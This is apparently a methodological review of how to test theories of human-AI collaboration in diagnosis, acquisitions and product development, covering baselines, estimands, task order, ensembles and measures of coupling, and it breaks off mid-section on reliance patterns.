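# Testing theories of AI-human collaboration in clinical diagnosis, acquisition evaluation and product development

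## What is being tested, and the terms the tests use

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system both contribute to one result, such as a diagnosis, a valuation or a design. The person may make the decision with advice from the AI, hand over part of the job, or check what the AI has produced. Some researchers build formal models of two agents with different strengths and use them to predict who should do what, and in which order. Others run experiments or collect records to test whether people working with AI systems behave as predicted.

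So far, more has been predicted than tested. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, conclude from a simulation that a human and an AI do best together when a strong human expert goes first and the AI refines the result. According to Sen and Jakkaraju, most organisations do the reverse, with the AI producing a broad set of options or drafts and a person picking among them. Researchers have rarely compared that practice with the alternatives either. The "human" in such a simulation is a rule for weighing past outcomes, and only observation can show whether a physician or a board considering a takeover behaves like that rule. Sen and Jakkaraju did add a demonstration on past mergers, which they describe as deliberately limited to one field and one family of statistical methods.

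### Ten cases, read alone and together

Suppose a doctor and an AI read the same ten patient files, and later tests have settled the correct diagnosis in each. The doctor alone gets six right and the AI alone gets eight. With the AI's answers at hand, the doctor gets seven. (A real study would use a second, comparable group of doctors for the last score, since the first doctor would remember the files.)

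| | Cases 1–5 | Case 6 | Cases 7–8 | Case 9 | Case 10 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 6 |
| AI alone | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | 8 |
| Doctor with AI | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 7 |

The doctor scored seven with AI and six alone, so there is *augmentation*, which means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. There is no *synergy*, which requires the person with AI to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone, because the AI scored eight alone. Both definitions follow *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). Synergy was possible here, since a doctor who always knew which of the two answers to trust would have scored nine, and discussing case 10 might have produced a diagnosis that neither had thought of.

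The eight is the *AI-alone baseline*, the AI's score on the same cases with no person involved. Leave it out and the study reports a gain of one case, while its readers never learn that the AI unaided would have done better still. A trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts, shows how much can hang on this number. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and the median score was 76% for those with the language model GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference well within chance. On those two figures alone, one would guess that the model had little to offer. But GPT-4 working by itself scored 92%, which turns the finding into a puzzle about why the physicians got so little out of it. (The trial did not measure why.)

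Most studies don't measure how well the AI performs alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 measured differences in people's performance with and without AI, and only 171 included a score for the AI alone. In those cases, the person and AI together performed worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

A single experiment can show augmentation both with and without synergy. The 2024 paper describes one in which participants classified photographs of birds and tried to spot fake hotel reviews, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy because the combination beat both people and the AI alone. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, a large gain but still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize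 that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI on it.

If they are right, the relative skill of the two partners is a *moderator*, a condition that changes the size or direction of an effect. Time pressure may be another. If letting the doctor go first adds two correct diagnoses in every ten cases on a quiet afternoon but none in a crowded emergency department, then time pressure moderates the effect of the order. Comparing studies can easily suggest a moderator, but it is hard to establish one that way, because studies that differ in one respect tend to differ in several.

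### Who goes first, and what exactly to measure

In *parallel work*, the doctor and the AI each read the ten files without seeing the other's answers, and someone then combines the two sets. Modellers call such tasks modular. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a version in which an answer stands if the person and the AI agree on it, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. In the example, a second doctor would have to read cases 6 to 9, and also case 10 if the first doctor and the AI gave different wrong diagnoses.

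In *sequenced work*, one agent goes first and the other builds on the result. The work is *human-first* or *AI-first*, depending on who makes the first judgment. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in diagnosis in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave their own first and revised it after seeing the AI's.

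In that trial the clinician made the final decision in both orders, whereas in Sen and Jakkaraju's model the agent that goes second finishes the task. The term "human-first" does not specify who makes the final decision. A trial in which the doctor answers, looks at the AI's view and answers again is therefore only a partial test of a model in which the AI does the final refining.

Even with the order settled, "does going first help?" is too loose to test because it leaves out which doctors and cases it covers, what the comparison is, and how much practice the doctors have had. The *estimand* is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, stated before anyone analyses the data. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US drug regulator's guidance on clinical trials, distinguishes the estimand from the method of estimation and from the resulting number, which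 it calls the estimate.

For the ten files, one estimand would be the difference in the share of correct final diagnoses between hospital physicians who write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and those who see the AI's first. This estimand covers files of this kind and the physicians' first use of the system. The same difference after three months of use would be a separate estimand and could have the opposite sign. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines separate estimands for first use, for the change as people get used to the tool, and for what happens when they then lose it.

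A study bears on a theory only if it estimates the quantity the theory makes a claim about. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative method, asks researchers to define that quantity in terms that exist outside any statistical model, so that readers can compare it with the theory. For example, a model might predict an advantage for experts who go before the AI rather than after it. A trial that compares doctors with AI to doctors without it does not test that prediction, however careful the trial, because it estimates the effect of having AI, not the effect of order.

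### What each kind of evidence can show

A randomised experiment can show that an arrangement causes a difference. Developers usually report an AI's accuracy on a stored set of cases, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that this score does not show what would happen if a person used the AI as an aid. An experiment can test that directly. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later gap in their scores comes from the arrangement, give or take luck. Such experiments are often unrealistic, however. Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians an hour for up to six vignettes, written cases that stand in for live patients, and they call the effects they saw hypothesis-generating. An experiment also tends to measure an average effect without explaining it, unless its designers record the steps that led to the result.

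A case study follows one decision or a few in depth, through interviews, documents and drafts. It suits decisions that will not recur. *Causal Inference in Strategy Research Lovely or Likely* (2024) treats strategic decisions as unique products of their context and cites the argument that only deep contextual or historical analysis can support causal claims about them, while granting that such analysis is hard to generalise from. On the question of order, a case study could establish that the analysts in one takeover drafted their valuation before anyone opened the AI's, and could trace what they changed afterwards and why. It might also reveal a step that the model leaves out, such as a lawyer's veto. It cannot show how often any of this happens, or show directly what the same board would have done in the other order.

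Implementation data are the records a system leaves in ordinary use of what the AI recommended and what the person saw and chose. They cover large numbers of decisions with real stakes, but they often measure agreement with the AI rather than accuracy. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, reports on 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians picked a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians had access to the list when they picked, so the same percentage could result from the AI being right that often or from the clinicians following it. Separating the two requires an independent judgment of each case, and showing that the system helped requires a comparison with visits that didn't use it.

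### Three settings with different answer keys

Which of these methods is practical depends on the decision under study. Clinical diagnosis, the evaluation of mergers and acquisitions, and product development differ on four features that matter for testing. The entries below describe typical cases, and exceptions are easy to find.

| | Clinical diagnosis | Mergers and acquisitions | Product development |
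|---|---|---|---|
| Does the right answer become known? | Usually, from later tests or the course of the illness | In part; success is open to dispute, and a rejected deal has no outcome | For launched products, mostly; rejected ideas stay untested |
| How soon? | Hours to months | Years | Weeks for a trial with customers, longer for sales |
| How often does the decision recur? | Many times a day | Rarely for any one firm | Regularly, with many ideas for each launch |
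| What does an error cost? | Missed or late treatment, or needless treatment | A very large sum, hard to recover | Development money, or a good product forgone |

Diagnosis comes closest to the ten files. The correct answer isn't always known, since some illnesses pass without anyone confirming what they were, and the diagnosis at discharge often differs from the one at admission. Still, a researcher can collect hundreds of cases with a trustworthy answer in a reasonable time, which helps explain why 149 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed were medical.

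Acquisitions are harder to study, and the long wait for results is only part of the reason. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* finds, in a sample of US bank mergers, that the more successful managers believed their earlier acquisitions had been, the worse their current one performed. So a study can't rely on asking managers whether the AI helped. If a reputation for good deals rests on the same unreliable impressions, a study also can't easily identify the strong experts that Sen and Jakkaraju's prediction depends on.

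Deals are rare for a single firm, but Sen and Jakkaraju's demonstration uses 33,860 of them, from 2008 to 2020. It can use so many because the *cumulative abnormal return* serves as a substitute for the right answer. This is how far a share price moves beyond what the movement of the whole market would predict, summed over the days around the announcement. It is available within days, but it measures what investors expect of the deal, which may not be how the deal turns out.

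Product development lies between the two. A firm can show fifty ideas to customers within a month and get a usable signal, so experiments are feasible, but customer ratings predict sales imperfectly. Ideas the firm drops have no sales record, so a study of launches alone will miss any good idea that the person or the AI rejected.

### Why the question matters for safety

Both law and industry rely on people as a safeguard. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (National Law Review). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that companies that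 sell chatbots warn users that the system makes mistakes and recommend that they check its responses.

All of this assumes that the person will notice an error and act on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as monitoring plus intervention, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. When people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so, the arrangement gives only an illusion of control. In the ten files, the AI was wrong on cases 6 and 10, and so was the doctor working with it. Although the doctor's own score rose by one, the doctor caught neither error and gave up a correct diagnosis on case 6.

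Real people do better than that, but they still leave many of the AI's errors uncorrected. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, which ranged from skin lesions to fake news, people whose own judgment was right kept to it 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. The 80% covers only the AI errors that the person's first judgment opposed. The AI was wrong on about 23% of cases, and the person's first judgment opposed it on 13%. On the remaining tenth or so, both had made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted a second look. Together, these averages imply that people corrected a little under half of the AI's errors.

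The parallel arrangement, with a second person to break ties, was more accurate overall in all ten datasets. But when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the first person only 47% of the time. The arrangement was still more accurate overall because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. A hospital that considered only overall accuracy would choose the parallel arrangement and get more correct diagnoses, but it would also accept more of the AI's mistakes.

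## What the models predict about who should do what, and in which order

The advice to let a strong expert go first comes from a simulation small enough to work through by hand. This is worth doing because some of the simulation's predictions depend on details that have little to do with people or AI.

Sen and Jakkaraju have rewritten and retitled the paper since its 2025 version. An earlier draft contrasted a person who searches by rules of thumb with an AI that follows strict rules. They now call that contrast untenable, because rules of thumb have been central to AI since the 1950s. In the current version, the two agents decide in almost the same way and differ mainly in how much weight they give to older results. Sen and Jakkaraju have also changed the predictions and dropped one.

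### Two rules that differ in memory

Each agent makes a sequence of yes-or-no decisions and never revises them. Each decision turns out good (1) or bad (0). Three numbers define the set-up. The scope, *N*, is the number of decisions an agent makes, and it is larger for the AI than for the person because software can work through much longer sequences. The interdependence, *K*, is the number of an agent's latest results that feed into its next decision. The coupling, *C*, is the number of the first agent's results that the second inherits as a starting point. In parallel work, *C* is zero and each agent starts from random results.

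To take its next decision, an agent averages its last K results. If the average is 0.5 or more, the next result is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The AI gives all K results equal weight. The person's weights rise in equal steps, so that the oldest result counts once, the next one twice and the newest K times. With x₁ as the oldest result and x_K as the newest:

AI's average = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_K) ÷ K

Person's average = (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + K·x_K) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + K)

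Suppose K is 5 and the last five results were 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, or three failures followed by two successes. The AI's average is 2/5, which is below the threshold, so its next result is 0. The person's average is (4 + 5)/15, or 9/15, which is above the threshold, so the person's next result is 1. The results differ because the person gives more weight to recent results, while the AI weights all five equally.

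Sen and Jakkaraju base the person's rule on behavioural research in which people give recent outcomes more weight, and they argue that this tendency is stronger when a task is long and complex. The AI's rule represents consistency, since an algorithm treats its thousandth decision the same way as its first. They state that real AI systems don't work by equal-weight averaging. They also allow a sceptical reading in which the model compares any two searchers, one of whom is more influenced by recent results. On that reading, the predictions about order should also hold for two people who differ in this way.

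A third rule ignores the past and makes every decision by coin flip. An earlier draft linked this to AI "hallucination". The current version calls the rule *memoryless stochastic adaptation* and drops the comparison, because hallucination means confident error that follows a pattern.

An agent's payoff is the share of its results that equal 1, and the joint payoff is the average of the two agents' payoffs. If the five results above are the first five in a task of ten decisions, the person's remaining five results are all 1, for a payoff of 0.7 over all ten decisions. The AI's remaining five are all 0, for a payoff of 0.2. The joint payoff is 0.45.

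The letters N, K and C come from a family of models that management researchers borrowed from evolutionary biology. In those models, the value of each choice depends on K other choices, so improving one can make another worse, and a searcher can get stuck on a solution that no single change would improve. Sen and Jakkaraju say that theirs is not a standard NK model. They say every decision adds to the payoff separately and the one best outcome is a row of ones, so a large K means a long memory rather than a hard problem.

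### Predictions about parallel and sequenced work

For parallel work, the current version predicts the highest joint payoff when the AI's scope is moderately larger than the person's and the person's task has little interdependence. In an earlier draft, the best ratio was about five to one, and the payoff fell once the AI's scope exceeded six times the person's. The 2025 version also included the proposition that AI often substitutes for people in parallel work. The current version omits this proposition, so an experiment on whether AI can replace the person would test an abandoned claim.

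For AI-first work, Sen and Jakkaraju predict that the gains shrink as C, which measures how much the person inherits from the AI, rises, because a person who inherits many results relies too heavily on the latest ones. This is sometimes misread as a prediction that heavy human reworking of AI output lowers the payoff, partly because a label in an earlier draft describes a high C as "excessive application" of the person's style of search. But a doctor who receives forty findings from an AI and changes none of them has a high C without having reworked anything. The two predictions need separate tests, and the current model supports only the one about inheritance.

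The central prediction is that when the human works first, the joint payoff is highest if that person performs well and the AI builds on their work. Sen and Jakkaraju find that this gives the highest payoff of all the settings they tried, because equal weighting preserves a good start. After a low-performing person the ranking reverses, and an AI that decides by coin flip does better than one that builds on what it inherits. In their robustness checks, an AI that builds on the person's work does best when the coupling is low to moderate, with two or four inherited decisions.

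An earlier draft reported an average joint payoff of 0.68 when the AI followed an expert and a maximum of 0.43 when the AI went first. The second figure is odd, since flipping a coin for every decision would give 0.5.

### What the rules imply when worked by hand

Sen and Jakkaraju describe "absorbing regimes", in which a run of good or bad results tends to continue. Under the rules as written, it always continues. Suppose the AI's average reaches 0.5, so that its next result is 1. The window then loses its oldest result and gains a 1, so the average cannot fall, and the result after that is also 1. The person's rule also repeats a 1, because when the window moves, each older 1 loses one unit of weight, at most K in total, while the new 1 adds K units. By the same reasoning, a 0 is always followed by another 0 under either rule. Each agent's first decision under its rule therefore determines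 all the later ones.

This is hard to reconcile with the description of the person's rule as quick to correct mistakes but volatile, because neither rule can ever correct a mistake. The rules differ only in which starting results lead to a row of ones and which lead to a row of zeros.

Even that difference often cancels out. The start 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 favours the person, but swapping its 0s and 1s gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, which favours the AI by the same margin. When K is 5, each rule turns 16 of the 32 possible starts into a row of ones. More generally, if averages never land exactly on 0.5, swapping every 0 and 1 in the starting results also swaps every later result. If the starts are also fair and random, good and bad runs are equally common, and the average joint payoff is exactly 0.5 for any scope and coupling and for either order.

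One source of the differences is how the formula treats ties. When K is 2, the possible starts are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The person's rule turns two of them into a row of ones. The AI's rule does this for three, because the average of 1 and 0 is 0.5 and the formula counts a tie as good. If it counted ties as bad, the AI would succeed from only one of the four starts. In an earlier draft, the formula turned an average of 0.5 into a 1, but the worked example turned it into a 0. With ties counted as good and fair random starts, no arrangement can average below 0.5, so the 0.43 in that draft suggests that the simulation did not follow the formula.

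The peak at a moderate AI scope is also hard to reproduce from these rules. With K fixed at 2, the AI's expected payoff is 0.70 for ten decisions and 0.745 for a hundred, and it keeps rising towards 0.75. For other values of K it may stay flat, but it has no peak in the middle. If the simulation does produce a peak, something other than these rules causes it, and it would make sense to rerun the code before paying for an experiment to test it.

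The other source of differences is selection, and the central prediction depends on it. In the model, a "high-performing" person is one whose first-stage results came out well. Sen and Jakkaraju compare the runs in which such a person went first with AI-first runs in general, so only the human-first runs are selected for a good start. When both orders get the same good start, the order makes no difference. If the first-stage results are all ones, whoever goes second continues them, and the joint payoff is 1.

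The model can't represent an expert who goes second, because a person who goes second has no first-stage results. Testing the prediction by having experts work either before or after the AI would therefore require another definition of expertise, such as a record of past accuracy. If experts did better going first, organisations would still have a good reason to change the usual order, but the result would not show that experts did better because of how people and machines weigh the past.

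### An average of two scores cannot show synergy

Because the joint payoff is an average, it can never exceed the larger of the two individual payoffs. In the best human-first case, the person, the AI and the pair all score 1, so the pair's score is no better than the person's own. In the example with payoffs of 0.7 and 0.2, the pair scores 0.45, well below the person's 0.7. The 2025 version nevertheless referred to "complementarity" between people and AI.

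The current version partly answers this objection. Sen and Jakkaraju accept that the payoff adds up the agents' results and cannot capture gains beyond the sum of the parts. They now use "complementarity" in a narrower sense, in which a person and an AI do better together than two agents of the same kind would on the same task. In parallel work, this happens when the person's rule scores better on the person's share and the AI's rule scores better on the AI's share. Complementarity in this sense means that each agent has the right job, which falls short of the synergy that would require gains beyond the sum of the parts and that this model cannot show.

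By the same arithmetic, if the person's results are all zeros, an AI that builds on them also gets zeros, and the joint payoff is 0. An AI that flips coins instead gets about half of its decisions right, which raises the joint payoff to 0.25. Flipping coins for the person's share as well would raise it to 0.5, so in the model, leaving out a first searcher this weak gives a higher payoff. A test of this prediction therefore needs an AI-alone baseline. Without one, researchers may attribute to collaboration a gain that comes from ignoring one of the collaborators.

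The model's agents see only a list of earlier results and can't bring in new information about the case, which may matter more than any of the points above. A real physician who reviews an AI's diagnosis can also read the patient's file, and so can an AI that reviews the physician's. In the ten files, the AI was right on three cases that the doctor got wrong. A second agent that saw only the doctor's answers would have had no way to get those three right. In Sen and Jakkaraju's own demonstration on takeover announcements, the person contributes knowledge of which variables to use, which has no counterpart in the simulation.

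### Combining answers to the same question

*Human-AI Ensembles* (Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) starts from that missing piece, the information each side holds. In an *ensemble*, as with the ten files, both sides answer the same question in parallel and someone combines their answers, here by averaging or voting. In Sen and Jakkaraju's version, the person and the AI each complete a separate set of decisions, and the model averages their scores.

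The distinction matters because an average of answers can beat both of the people or machines that gave them. Choudhary and colleagues explain the arithmetic with guesses about the length of a pole. For numerical estimates, with errors squared, the following holds exactly:

error of the combined guess = average error of the members − diversity of their guesses

Diversity here is the average squared distance between the members' guesses and the combined guess. In their example, the pole is 5 metres long and the guesses are 5 and 6. The combined guess is 5.5, with a squared error of 0.25. The members' squared errors are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, and the diversity is 0.25. The combined guess has a smaller squared error than the members' average, but a larger one than the better member's. If the first guess had been 4.5, one member would have guessed too low and the other too high, and the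 combined guess of 5.25 would have been closer than either.

More disagreement doesn't always improve the combined guess. In a second example, the guesses are 8 and 6. Diversity rises to 1, but the combined guess of 7 is further from the truth than the earlier 5.5, because both members guessed too high and their errors didn't cancel out. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that an ensemble is more likely to beat its best member when the members make different errors and each is at least somewhat better than chance. They cite studies by J. Scott Armstrong in which combining judgments reduced error by 3% to 24%, and by 12.5% on average, though these studies didn't combine people with modern AI.

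A person's errors should differ from an AI's for two reasons: the two process the same data differently, and the person may have data the AI can't get. The argument relies more on the second reason. Choudhary and colleagues call data that people can digitize Type I, which both the person and the AI can use, and data available only to the person Type II. In hiring, a CV is Type I, while an interviewer's impression of a candidate's manner is Type II, as is anything that privacy law keeps out of the system.

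Type II data matters because of a mathematical result about neural networks, the kind of software behind most current AI. For a broad class of patterns, some network can reproduce the pattern as closely as one likes. So with enough Type I data and computing power, some network could in principle do at least as well as any person on that data. Finding that network may be impractical, but a person has no guaranteed advantage if everything relevant is already in the file.

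Experiments commonly use written vignettes, which turn the whole case into Type I data because the researchers have already decided what to write down. If Choudhary and colleagues are right, such experiments will tend to make physicians look less useful than they are at the bedside, where they also see how the patient walks in. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored far above the physicians on written cases. That result fits this account, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that GPT-4 was better at diagnosis.

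Choudhary and colleagues offer a theory of what ought to work, and say they could not point to widespread use of human-AI ensembles when they wrote. The theory is meant for decisions such as hiring, choosing investments, buying firms and launching products, where plenty of past data exists and people agree on how to measure accuracy. A chatbot trial can still borrow their reasoning, but a disappointing result would not refute the theory, because it excludes generative AI.

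### What kind of solution the work produces

The other rival account predicts what kind of solution each way of combining people with AI will produce. *Combining Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Raisch and Fomina, 2025) covers problems that an organisation has not solved before, where there is no answer key and success may depend on looking in the right place. It predicts that, compared with people working alone, autonomous search yields more solutions far from what the organisation already does, sequential search yields more solutions close to existing practice, and interactive search, in which people and AI work back and forth, yields more solutions that recombine existing elements.

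None of these is better in general, since a local solution is valuable to a firm whose product needs a small improvement but useless to one whose product no longer has a market. Raisch and Fomina's predictions therefore concern the mix of solutions, and a study that records only whether the final answer was right cannot test them. Diagnosis is a poor setting for testing the theory because a diagnosis is no better for being unusual. Product development is a better setting because researchers can measure how far a proposal departs from the firm's existing products and, separately, how much customers like it.

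Interactive search also describes much ordinary use of chatbots, but Sen and Jakkaraju's simulation does not cover it, because in their model the work passes from one agent to the other only once. *Hybrid Problem-Solving with Large Language Models* (Raisch, 2025), a reply to two published letters about the theory, discusses systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A study in which participants chat freely with an AI counts as interactive search, even if its designers call it human-first because the person typed the first message.

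### Where the three accounts part ways

The accounts overlap less than their common subject suggests, but they conflict over what the AI should see. For a financial analyst whose forecasts are only a little better than chance, Choudhary and colleagues would have the AI make its own forecast from the data and then combine the two, since a weak forecaster with different errors can still help. Sen and Jakkaraju would also keep the AI from building on the analyst's work, but they would have it explore at random instead of offering an informed second opinion. Both accounts imply, for different reasons, that the AI should not see a weak first judgment.

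The models disagree when the analyst is strong. Sen and Jakkaraju want the AI to build on the expert's work, because a good start carries through to the end. The reasoning of Choudhary and colleagues suggests that the AI should work separately, because an AI that starts from the expert's forecast will tend to repeat the expert's errors, and combining two forecasts with similar errors gains little. An experiment can settle this for a given task by showing the same AI the same cases with and without the expert's answer, and comparing how much it adds to the expert's work. The result may well differ between tasks. An expert's choice of which variables matter may give an AI a great deal to build on, while an expert's finished diagnosis may mostly pull the AI towards agreement.

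Raisch and Fomina could agree with either side about accuracy and still expect a drawback when the AI starts from the expert's work, because their theory predicts solutions closer to what the firm already knows. For a routine valuation, that could be exactly what a firm wants. For a product in a new market, it could mean many careful refinements of the wrong idea. Sen and Jakkaraju's model also allows for this, since a bad start affects the final result as much as a good one does.

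The table lists each prediction with an observation that would count against it. An observation counts only if the study meets the prediction's conditions, and a single contrary study would rarely be enough to reject a prediction. "Expert" means someone the researchers identified by past record before the experiment began.

| Prediction | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| In parallel work, AI can often take the person's place. | Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025 version only | On most tasks, putting an AI in the person's role lowers the joint score. |
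| Parallel work goes best when the AI's share of the decisions is moderately larger than the person's. | Sen and Jakkaraju | The joint score stays level or keeps rising as the AI's share grows. |
| An expert followed by AI does better than AI followed by an expert. | Sen and Jakkaraju | Experts whom the researchers assign at random to go second do as well as those who go first, or better. |
| An AI that goes second carries the first agent's errors forward as readily as its successes. | Sen and Jakkaraju | The AI corrects most of the errors it inherits and leaves most of the correct work alone. |
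| In AI-first work, the gain shrinks as the person has to build on more of the AI's decisions. | Sen and Jakkaraju | The gain holds steady or grows as the person inherits more. |
| Heavy human reworking of AI output lowers the payoff. | A common reading of Sen and Jakkaraju; the current model does not imply it | People whom the researchers instruct to revise more of the output finish with results that are as good or better. |
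| After a weak first searcher, broad random exploration by the AI does better than building on the person's work. | Sen and Jakkaraju | After weak starts, the AI that builds on the person's work does as well or better. |
| Combined answers are more likely to beat the better member when both members are better than chance and make different errors. | Choudhary and colleagues | Combinations that meet both conditions beat the better member no more often than combinations that don't. |
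| A person's value to the combination comes largely from information the AI cannot use. | Choudhary and colleagues | Withholding that information from the person leaves the accuracy of the combination unchanged. |
| Compared with people alone, autonomous search gives more distant solutions, sequential search more local ones and interactive search more recombinations. | Raisch and Fomina | Raters who don't know how each solution arose find no such differences, or find them reversed. |

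## Turning a prediction into quantities that can be measured

To test the prediction that an expert followed by AI does better than AI followed by an expert, an experimenter has to decide who counts as an expert, what "followed by" requires of the AI, and how to score the result. Two careful researchers could make these decisions differently and get opposite answers from the same hospital.

### Expertise

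The nearest real equivalent of the expert in Sen and Jakkaraju's model is someone with a record of accuracy on cases with known answers. Job titles and years of service are easier to collect, but they may have little to do with how a person works with AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) compared 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with and without AI. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict how much a radiologist gained from the AI. Accuracy without AI did not reliably predict the gain either, but it is still worth measuring because the theory is about performance.

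The record should come from different cases than the ones that measure the AI's effect. Suppose a radiologist has an unlucky run on thirty unassisted readings. Her luck will probably be closer to normal when she reads the same cases with AI, so she will seem to have improved, while a colleague who started with a lucky run will seem to have got worse. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain significantly more from AI when Yu and colleagues used the same readings to measure both skill and benefit, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Separate cases also avoid the selection problem in Sen and Jakkaraju's simulation.

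Establishing a record also takes many cases. For a doctor who gets 60% of diagnoses right in the long run, the standard error is about 15 percentage points on ten cases and 5 on a hundred, so ten cases are too few to reliably distinguish this doctor from one who gets 80% right. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment in which 758 management consultants completed a task without AI before the researchers randomly assigned some of them to use it. Measuring skill first kept the AI from affecting the measure, but a single task provides limited evidence of skill.

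### Breadth of search

The model's scope is the number of decisions an agent makes. In product development, the closest equivalent is the number of options someone considers, but a raw count is misleading when options repeat. For example, a chatbot asked for a hundred kitchen gadgets may list the same vegetable slicer under several names.

To detect repeated ideas, researchers convert each idea into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) counts an idea as unique if its similarity to every earlier idea is below 0.8. It also estimates how many unique ideas a particular way of prompting could ever produce, using a method that ecologists use to count the fish in a pond. They mark each fish they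 catch, throw it back, and see how often they catch a marked one. Fewer repeats suggest a larger pool. If every idea is equally likely to come up, 100 draws from a pool of 100 ideas give about 63 distinct ones, while 100 draws from a pool of 1,000 give about 95.

The cut-off of 0.8 is a choice, so a researcher should check it against people's judgment of which ideas are the same. Averaging the similarity of all pairs avoids a cut-off. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) used that measure and found that AI-generated ideas were more alike than human ones in all five datasets it examined. An AI that lists ten times as many options as a person may therefore have much less than ten times the breadth, so a test of the prediction about scope should report both the total number of options and the number of distinct ones.

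Sen and Jakkaraju also measure how much of the search goes unused. When the AI went first with four to six times the person's scope, it generated over 3.5 times as many interim solutions as the person used. They call the surplus "search wastage". A product team could compute the same ratio from its own records, but a high ratio isn't necessarily bad. If someone reads fifty ideas and develops only the best one, the other forty-nine may still have been worth reading.

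### Coupling

In the model, coupling is the number of the first agent's results that the second agent starts from. Outside the model, what one side hands over can differ from what the other side reuses, so a researcher can control what is handed over but has to measure how much of it is reused.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, measure it for text. In one of their experiments, 400 people wrote a short sales pitch for a digital camera, half of them with an AI assistant. Jo and Raghavan split each final pitch into overlapping runs of three words and traced where each run first appeared:

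adoption = runs that came from the AI ÷ all runs in the final text

A run of words that the participant had already typed into the prompt counts as the participant's own. Median adoption was 0.87 among people rewarded for quality and 0.67 among people rewarded for originality. Matching words misses paraphrase, so a second version of the measure uses embeddings. It correlated strongly with the first.

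These participants chose how much of the AI's text to reuse, and those who reused little may be better writers. Comparing heavy and light users therefore shows little about the effect of coupling, which is why Jo and Raghavan call this part of their analysis purely descriptive. To test the prediction that gains shrink as the person inherits more, a researcher could randomly assign people to receive two, five or ten of the AI's findings, then use adoption to check whether they worked from what they received.

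When the AI goes second, researchers can measure coupling by how much of the person's work reappears in the AI's answer. Some overlap will occur anyway, because both have read the same file and both may be right. To allow for this, Everett and colleagues' trial of AI as a first or second opinion compared 29 cases in which the AI had received the clinician's diagnoses with 29 matched cases in which it had not. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received them and 3% of the cases where it had not. The difference of 45 percentage points is a better measure of coupling than the 48% alone. The overlap was higher even though the AI had been instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's input, so a researcher who wants parallel work should keep the person's answer out of the AI's input.

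### Which order a trial tests

In most trials called human-first, the doctor also makes the final decision, so the order is human, AI, human. Sen and Jakkaraju's model lacks this last step, in which the doctor can undo what the AI has done. If the AI corrects a wrong diagnosis and the doctor changes it back, the trial records an error that could not occur in the model. The results of such trials are therefore only weak evidence for or against the model's prediction that letting the doctor start is an advantage.

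| What happens in the trial | Actual order | Counterpart in the theories |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the AI's answer, then decides | AI, human | AI-first sequence |
| The person answers, sees the AI's answer, then decides again | human, AI, human | None in Sen and Jakkaraju's model, where work changes hands once |
| The person answers, and the AI reads that answer and decides | human, AI | Human-first sequence |
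| Both answer the same question separately, and a rule combines the answers | parallel | The ensemble of Choudhary and colleagues |
| The person and the AI chat freely until the person is satisfied | back and forth | Raisch and Fomina's interactive search |

A second-opinion trial like the one by Everett and colleagues already produces most of the data needed to test the model, because the AI writes an answer after reading the clinician's. If graders scored that answer as final, the researchers would have an arm in which the clinician answers first and the AI answers last, without recruiting anyone else. It would be an imperfect substitute, since clinicians might write a different first answer if they knew the AI's would be final.

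### Eight patterns of reliance

One advantage of the order human, AI, human is that it records what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes each case by three digits, for the person's first judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The code 100 means that the person was right at first but the AI and the final decision were wrong, which is automation bias. The eight possible codes are called *reliance patterns*.

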